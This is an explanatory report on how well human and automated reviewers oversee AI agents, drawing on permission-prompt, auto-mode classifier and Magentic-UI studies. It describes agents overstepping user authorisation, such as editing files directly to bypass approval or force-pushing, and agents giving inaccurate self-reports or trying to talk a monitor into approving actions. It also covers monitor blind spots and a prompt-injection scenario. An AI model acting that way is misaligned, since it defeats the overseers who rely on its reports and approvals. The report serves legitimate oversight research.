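# Does giving human reviewers context up front help them oversee AI agents? The evidence on review quality

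## What reviewing an agent involves and how its quality is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a set of files. It acts on its own between instructions, and some of its actions are hard to undo, so companies and regulators usually want a person to be able to refuse an action, stop a run or throw out a result. This work is called human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

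An overseer can work from the raw record of what the agent did, or can first read a short statement of what the agent was trying to do and how. Reading the statement first will probably help her finish sooner and may make her surer of her verdict, but that doesn't necessarily mean she will be right more often. Much of the difficulty in this research is separating speed, confidence and accuracy.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small LED switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare speed with the light on and with the light off. The accepted method is to average each fly separately and then average across flies. The agent instead used one fly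 with plenty of labelled data to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the scientists' tolerance, and a reviewer who checked only the output would have passed it.

A reviewer without a summary has the output file and the trace, which is the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and what its tools returned. The flaw is in the trace, where the code picks out a single fly, but the reviewer has to find it. Traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, in which one question about the birthplaces of US presidents produced 90 messages and a log of 7,230 words.

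Whether context helps a reviewer depends on which facts it contains and where they came from. If the fly agent had put a summary at the top that read "computed mean speed with LED on and off across the flies", a reviewer who trusted it would have had less reason to open the code than with no summary. If the summary had instead read "used the best-labelled fly to represent the group", a biologist in that laboratory could have rejected the work in seconds.

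The context may cover the goal, the plan, the agent's reasons for a step, the assumptions behind it, the history of the run so far, and how uncertain the result is. The goal is the safest of these to rely on, at least when the user wrote it, because the agent did not write it. A reviewer can check a plan or a history against the trace, though this takes effort. Reasons are harder to check. Passi and Singh warn that an agent's own account of its reasoning is often inaccurate or incomplete, and they consider it a poor substitute for a reliable record. A statement of uncertainty helps only if the agent is wrong more often when it reports low confidence.

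An agent's assumptions may be the most valuable information for a reviewer and the least likely to be stated. In another task at the same laboratory, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible. Even a faithful summary of the agent's stated reasoning would leave out the mistake, because the agent never stated the assumption.

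### Before, during and after

A person can review an agent's work at three moments. The earliest is before the agent acts, usually through a permission prompt, which is a request to approve a single step. The reviewer can still prevent harm at this point, but she sees only one command and has to guess what led up to it and what comes next, so the agent's history and plan matter a great deal.

Monitoring happens while the agent works. It involves much the same reading as an audit, with a clock running, and the plan may change along the way. What helps can be quite modest. Ryo, the lead researcher on the fly project, plots the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate in a walking fly; if they do not, something has gone wrong upstream. The check is quick, and it depends on what he knows about flies and not on anything the agent reports about itself. (It would not reveal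 the one-frame shift.)

An audit takes place after the run, when the reviewer has the whole trace and no need to hurry. By then a deleted file may be gone for good, but the audit can still protect the next run. Gaube and colleagues use the term "systemic oversight" for the slower work of recalibrating, redesigning or retraining a system, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs.

Passi and Singh divide the work slightly differently. They count approval prompts as part of monitoring, and they add "steering", the work of restricting an agent's access, setting its budget and revising its plan before it starts. Steering also gives the user context for review, because a user who has revised the plan already knows what the agent should be doing.

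### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

To measure the quality of review, a researcher needs actions or outputs whose correct verdict is already known. She can then calculate two rates: the hit rate, which is the share of bad actions the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of good actions the reviewer rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper in which language models act as the overseer, uses the same convention.

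Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, combines the two rates. It assumes that every action arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that she rejects an action when her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Bad actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions of suspicion for good and bad actions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

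d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of zero rejects good and bad actions equally often. A positive c means she is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means she rejects readily.

In an invented example, reviewers without a summary reject 60% of bad actions and 20% of good ones. With a summary, they reject 45% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. The lower rows of the table assume 1,000 actions, of which 100 are bad.

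| | Without a summary | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 45% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Actions approved | 760 | 865 |
| Bad actions approved | 40 | 55 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 855 |

The summary has barely changed the reviewers' discrimination, but it has raised their threshold, so they need more evidence before they refuse anything. Asking the first group to be more lenient would have produced nearly the same result without a summary. At that group's original sensitivity, a false alarm rate of 10% would go with a hit rate of about 43%, so the summary has added roughly two percentage points to the hit rate at that false alarm rate.

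The last row shows how accuracy can mislead. With the summary, correct decisions rise from 78% to 85.5% because reviewers block 90 fewer good actions, but they also miss 15 more bad ones. If only accuracy were reported, the summary would look like a success. If half of the actions had been bad and the reviewers' error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 70% without the summary and 67.5% with it. In the table, the summary is a net gain only if a missed bad action does less than six times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is probably true for a mistyped search query, but it is not true for deleting a production database.

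An approval rate on its own is even less informative. If 100 of 1,000 requested actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 900. A reviewer who rejects every tenth request without reading it also approves 900, including about 90 of the bad ones. A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

Shifts in the criterion occur in real experiments. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. A "hit" in this task means spotting a theme that is present, so a lower c means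 accepting a theme on less evidence. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower among people who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation with cues about uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Prior knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion.

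Word puzzles are very different from agent traces, and each person judged only ten items in training and ten in the test, so the study could easily have missed a small difference in sensitivity. Extra material also may not always make people more accepting. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesizes the opposite effect for its language-model overseers, in which a longer trace gives them more to verify, so they reject more sound work.

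### Why context might help, and why it might not

Context can help reviewers by reducing how much they have to read. A person who must read thousands of words to reach a decision will skim or give up, and a good summary can help her find the parts that matter, though it saves no time if checking it takes as long as reading the trace. Context can also improve situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving and understanding the relevant state of whatever one is supervising. Reviewers need this because the same command can be harmless at one point in a run and disastrous at another.

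Two well-known tendencies work against this. Anchoring is the tendency to let the first piece of information influence later judgement, so a reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion before forming her own is more likely to agree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where she misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The content of the context matters here because a reviewer can test a command against a statement such as "The user wants old log files removed", whereas "This command is safe" gives her a verdict.

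Both lines of thought go back at least to Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch for trouble. She argued that this arrangement erodes the skills it relies on, because operators who lack practice lose both their manual skill and the working knowledge of the process they need to diagnose a fault. Citing vigilance studies, she also wrote that people can pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And where a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more dimensions, she called the monitor's job "an impossible task", because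 nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.

Bainbridge's paper is usually cited for its pessimism about supervision, but it also contains one of the better arguments for context. Operators in manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that understanding and must decide on minimal information. A reviewer who sees an agent's permission prompt without context is in much the same position, and a summary is meant to give her in a paragraph what the operators gained before their shift. It is less clear that a paragraph can do this, because the operators built their understanding by watching the process and predicting what it would do.

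Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the worry to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face a stream of approval requests, grow tired of them and stop attending to what they approve. They also lose the skills they need to notice mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills in practice. The paper partly accepts the reply that better explanations and logs will fix this, but argues that readers seldom engage with each detail, that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. It also cites a finding that experienced developers assumed a coding agent's plan accurately represented what the agent would do, which suggests that showing reviewers the plan may not be enough.

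They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, training will favour whatever wins approval, including confident summaries that are easy to skim. Summaries would then increasingly raise the reviewer's threshold, as in the example above, without making bad actions easier to spot.

This is a position paper, and its evidence for lasting decline comes largely from self-reports and from studies of people who use AI to do their work. None of that evidence measures whether people who review agents come to catch a smaller share of errors. To measure this, the paper proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system, and planted errors carry some of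 the same risk. The paper also proposes that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which is nearly the opposite of giving them context up front.

Passi and Singh are more hopeful about giving people the right information. They hold that oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, having control over it, and intervening in time. They consider intervention of little use without the other three, since a user with a pause button still has to know when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning a few cues chosen to help a particular user recognise a particular failure in time. This fits the fly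 cases well, but it is based on fieldwork, not on a comparison of reviewers with and without such cues. The two papers are also not independent evidence, because Samir Passi co-wrote both.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. It does not use the word "meaningful", which often appears in policy debates about oversight. Providers must supply the system to deployers in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able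 to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. The article's most concrete procedure applies to remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, subject to exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of these requirements is binding yet, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amended Article 113 applies those dates to the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's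 *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk categories.

Article 14 sets no hit rate that an overseer must reach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement of effective oversight. The clause on automation bias is even weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. If the layout of an interface moves people's thresholds even when they know the task well, as Benk and Miller's result suggests, it is doubtful that a warning would protect them.

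Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that they cannot. He argues that the policies also do harm, because having a human overseer makes faulty systems seem legitimate and lets vendors and agencies avoid blame for them. Green wrote about government algorithms, before the current generation of agents, and "cannot" is probably too strong as a general claim. The invented reviewers above, with a d′ of 1.10, can tell good actions from bad, though they still let 40 of 100 bad ones through. Green's proposed remedy, which applies to agents with little change, is to require an agency that wants to rely on human oversight to first produce empirical evidence that its overseers can do the job.

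## Approving single commands in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs shell commands until it has finished. Until August 2026, by default it asked for approval before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These permission prompts give the reviewer very little context, and Anthropic has measured how people answer them.

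A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). Below the title, it shows a one-line description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can answer yes, yes and don't ask again for this kind of command, yes and switch to automatic checking, or no. If she answers no, the agent stops unless she adds a comment, in which case it continues with the comment as guidance.

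So the context she gets up front is a four-word label that the agent wrote. The prompt does not repeat her original request or list the steps since then, although she can scroll up to find them. It also doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete old build files and compile the program again. The same command deletes only the build folder in one project, but in another, whose build file contains different instructions, it deletes the source code and the project's whole history.

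*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative in this way. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had approved everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, but a command with a short label isn't enough to establish any of these.

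By June 2026, many Claude Code users had partly stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, for instance, which is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

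### How auto mode decides

Auto mode hands the approvals to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The mode began as an optional preview earlier in 2026, and on August 14 it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In current versions it is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project. The rest, mainly shell commands and network access, go to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. If it still blocks the action, the agent is told that the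 action was not allowed and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations, its one-line descriptions and the output of its tools. One reason is to stop the agent from persuading the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. When Anthropic left the explanations and outputs in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A person at a permission prompt, by contrast, does see the agent's one-line description.

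When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined with the messages included, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Even the user's own goal, which is the context an agent can least easily distort, can tip a reviewer towards approval.

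### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

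Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Keeping the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, but the testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

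Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the argument by Mitchell and colleagues that a stream of approval requests wears people out. But fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the fresh ones, the overall refusal rate would have been 17% instead of 13.6%, and testers would still have approved five in six dangerous commands.

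Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers, not from tracking each one over time. Anthropic does not report whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) written by AI agents. Across ten stages of increasing experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, with some fluctuation, and the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The rise in approvals does not by itself show that the reviewers had become careless.

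### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, either for the testers or for the classifier. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands would mean less if the classifier also blocked many harmless ones, but an earlier evaluation suggests that it rarely does. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The same evaluation included 52 real cases of agents overstepping, of which the classifier missed nine (17%). Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

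The nearest substitute for a human false alarm rate is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but well above zero. If they refused 10% of harmless commands, it would be about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers rarely refused dangerous commands, but the published numbers are not enough to determine how much of that came from failing to recognise danger and how much from a habit of saying yes.

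The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more closely, but it is hard to guess how much. Anthropic sells the product and published the result in a product announcement, without listing the commands. It also does not report how many different commands it used, or whether the one-line description changed with the command. The description matters to the question of context because a dangerous command labeled "Run the test suite" is a different test from one with an honest label.

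The experiment's larger gap on the question of context is that no group of testers received a more detailed prompt. It measures how badly people review with almost no context, but it doesn't show whether more context would help. The same testers might have clicked through a longer prompt just as fast.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

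These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged. If the pipeline tends to flag auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the auto mode figure will look better even when auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each step by hand. People who work like him put the riskiest tasks into the manual group. Even in manual sessions, a person may not have read every command, because many users had rules that let commands through. The comparison may still be right about which mode is safer, but it provides little evidence about what a careful reviewer can do.

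### Why users reject more plans than prompts

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of the single actions it asks about. This comparison is the closest the data comes to addressing the question of context.

Claude Code also has a separate mode in which the agent explores the project and writes a plan before it edits the source code. The user can compare the plan with what she wanted without having to decode shell syntax. She also reads it at a natural pause in the work, whereas requests to approve single commands interrupt her repeatedly. If context helps people review, we would expect them to push back more on plans than on single commands, and they do.

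But we would expect users to reject plans more often than commands for other reasons too. Rejecting a plan often means something different from rejecting a command. The button is labelled "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's documentation, and it lets the user tell the agent what to change. Many users who reject a plan are probably just revising it because they would prefer a different library or a smaller change. A plan also contains many decisions. If each step had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, a plan with 16 steps would draw at least one about 39% of the time, even if reviewers' judgement had not improved.

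The share of bad items almost certainly differs between plans and commands too. Most single commands are routine, while a plan commits the agent to one interpretation of a request that may have been vague. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad items and 1% of good ones, for both plans and commands. She would reject 39% of plans if 48% of them were bad, and 3% of commands if 2.5% of them were bad. These proportions are invented, but they show that one reviewer could produce both of Anthropic's figures without changing her sensitivity or threshold.

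Settling this question would require plans and commands that researchers already know to be good or bad. The first option on Claude Code's plan screen is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, so the user judges the plan and the classifier judges the commands that follow. This division of labour makes some sense on either reading, but it is unknown whether users catch bad plans reliably enough for it to work.

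### What context did for the automated reviewer

The classifier provides firmer evidence that context can improve review, though the reviewer in this case is a machine. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

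Anthropic did not publish false alarm rates from before and after the change, so some of the gain could come from the classifier blocking more readily. The change also added new rules about handling data, which are more like instructions than context. Still, the added facts came from the environment rather than the agent, which may be why they helped when the agent's explanations had hurt. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

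Wu and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly. They built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command causes hidden damage, such as deleting a source file, and paired each with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. A language model then approved or blocked the commands, with varying amounts of information. In some versions, the system first ran the command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a short report of what had changed.

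| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command alone and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding the dialogue reduced harm, but partly because the model blocked more commands overall, including more of the safe twins. Adding predicted effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false alarms. The model could tell the dangerous tasks from their safe twins only when it was given the record of what the command had done.

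The last two rows suggest that more context may not always be better. Once the model had the observed effects, adding the dialogue raised the number of tasks that ended in harm from one to eight out of 102. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this could be partly noise. Their tasks also favour effects over intentions, because destroying source code looks bad whatever the user asked for. In real work the user may want the same deletion, and then the approver needs to see the request as well.

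The reports could fit into a permission prompt. Their median size on the paper's other benchmark was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of system calls. Wu and colleagues tested the reports only on language models, so we don't know whether they would help a person, but they are a better candidate than a longer explanation from the agent.

### Independent tests of auto mode

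*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the worst results for auto mode. Its stress test used 128 prompts about running servers and releasing software. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, extent or risk of the change was not. The agent made 253 changes in response, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

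Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 93 of the 253 changes, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting it. For instance, when agents could not find the usual clean-up command, they got the same result by editing files directly. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.06, no better than a rule that blocks three actions in ten at random.

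Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases, which are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since then. The test had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that people would have done better. It does suggest that they might do better when a request has two readings, because the person who wrote it knows which one she meant and could use that knowledge if a prompt pointed out the ambiguity. The task in Anthropic's experiment was to spot a plainly destructive command, which does not require that knowledge.

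Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, but they used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so their results tell us more about the procedure than about the product. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. On the tasks with hidden damage, 62.7% ended in harm. The classifier blocked few of the dangerous commands and few of their safe twins (3.9%). This is as expected, because it was given the same text for both, and a person reading only the command would also have trouble telling them apart.

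The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He imagined a software package whose test instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package first, and could not see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack.

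Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this kind of attack, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with both auto mode and the prompts switched off, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, which seems reasonable given the other results.

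### Prompts with and without a stated purpose

To test the effect of context directly, researchers would show the same commands to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, tell only one group the purpose of each command, and count how many good and bad commands each group refused. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an AI agent's permission prompts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has the closest design. It divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens, and each person made 12 decisions. The simplest screen resembles a conventional prompt. The second adds the details of the action, and the third adds the relevant policy and a log of earlier steps. The fourth has the same facts as the third, but arranges them to show what the steps do together. Comparing the third and fourth screens isolates the effect of layout, but no two screens differ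 only in a statement of purpose. With 20 people per screen, the study could detect only fairly large differences.

Other recent experiments kept the information the same and varied something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave every participant the same descriptions of 18 actions and changed only which actions needed approval. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gave ten experienced developers and researchers the same facts about code changes, either as raw fragments or as an organised record. They scored 18 out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with the record, and approved nothing unsafe with either. When they tried the system on their own projects, they felt they understood the agent's changes faster. With so few people and errors, the scores can't show whether the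 record also improved their judgement.

Phone app permissions offer an older comparison. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), an online study with 473 participants, varied when an app asked for a permission and whether it gave a reason. Reasons had a stronger effect on people's decisions when the app showed them up front. This is decent evidence that a stated purpose changes what people approve, but not that they approve the right things, because sharing one's location with an app is largely a matter of preference, and an app designed to misuse the data can also give a good reason.

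## Summaries of a web agent's finished run: the Magentic-UI studies

Researchers have tested context more directly on people who review an agent's finished work than on people who answer permission prompts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people judged whether an agent had completed a web task correctly. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. This is probably the closest published test of whether better summaries help people review more accurately, because the researchers varied the summary and knew which answers were wrong. But every participant had some kind of summary, so the studies compare kinds of context and don't show how people review without any.

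### Reading the ordinary trace

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It grew out of Magentic-One, the team of agents mentioned earlier. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prototype keeps the user informed. The agent first proposes a plan in plain language, which the user can edit. During the run, each step of the plan appears as a banner with the agent's actions listed beneath it, next to a live view of the browser. When the agent finishes a step, its banner collapses into a short summary. The run ends with a final answer. To check it, the user can open the banners, page through screenshots or ask the agent follow-up questions.

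In the first study, participants used this display to run three tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results by hand. A pizza order was wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and a list of tuna appetizers was wrong in five of ten. The third task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The answer was wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts.

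The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but they still did not reach the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, because visitors have to tick a box on the aquarium's website to claim residency. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted the assumption as an error only if the participant had asked for something else, although a different assumption would have changed the total.

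Reading the log more carefully would not always have helped. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Many participants focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer looked odd. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. A wrong total for aquarium tickets looks much like a right one, so checking the trace only when the answer looks odd gives little protection against such errors.

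Both the person and the agent contributed to these failures, and a participant who spotted an error could still fail to get it fixed. The researchers next gave people finished runs so they could study reviewing on its own.

### Three ways to summarise a run

In the next study, 12 participants imagined they had set a task, left, and come back to a finished answer. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each with links to annotated screenshots, and kept the full trace available beside them.

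The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited text was a short passage that justified the answer and outlined the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The list of requirements and assumptions mostly left out the process. The requirements were a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right. For example, if the task was to find the price of a Friday train ticket, the search had to cover Friday. The assumptions were choices the agent made that affected the answer, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

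| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right outputs judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time on wrong outputs | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Average time on all outputs | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

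The counts in the table are worked out from the percentages in the paper. Reviewers did best with the list on both wrong and right outputs, so its advantage does not seem to come only from making them more willing to reject.

The tasks make this hard to interpret, however. Each design was always tested with the same three tasks, two with a wrong output and one with a right one. People using the flowchart judged a list of hikes in Yellowstone and a link to a dog genome archive, while people using the list of requirements judged two searches for gyms. The gym searches may have been easier to check. If all 12 participants had recognized one of the gym answers as wrong and only three of 11 had recognized the other, the result would also have been 65%.

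The scoring adds some uncertainty too, because for some tasks the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer. They did so for both wrong outputs shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Some participants who were counted as catching an error may therefore have suspected a problem but been unable to identify it.

Participants also took about two and a quarter minutes longer per task with the list than with the other designs (all times include thinking aloud). They complained that it was hard to see how the list's items fitted together, and they consulted the original trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. One participant said they had mainly had to check the whole run. This makes it harder to credit the summary itself, because the list may have worked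 partly by leaving participants unsatisfied, so that they went back to reconstruct what had happened.

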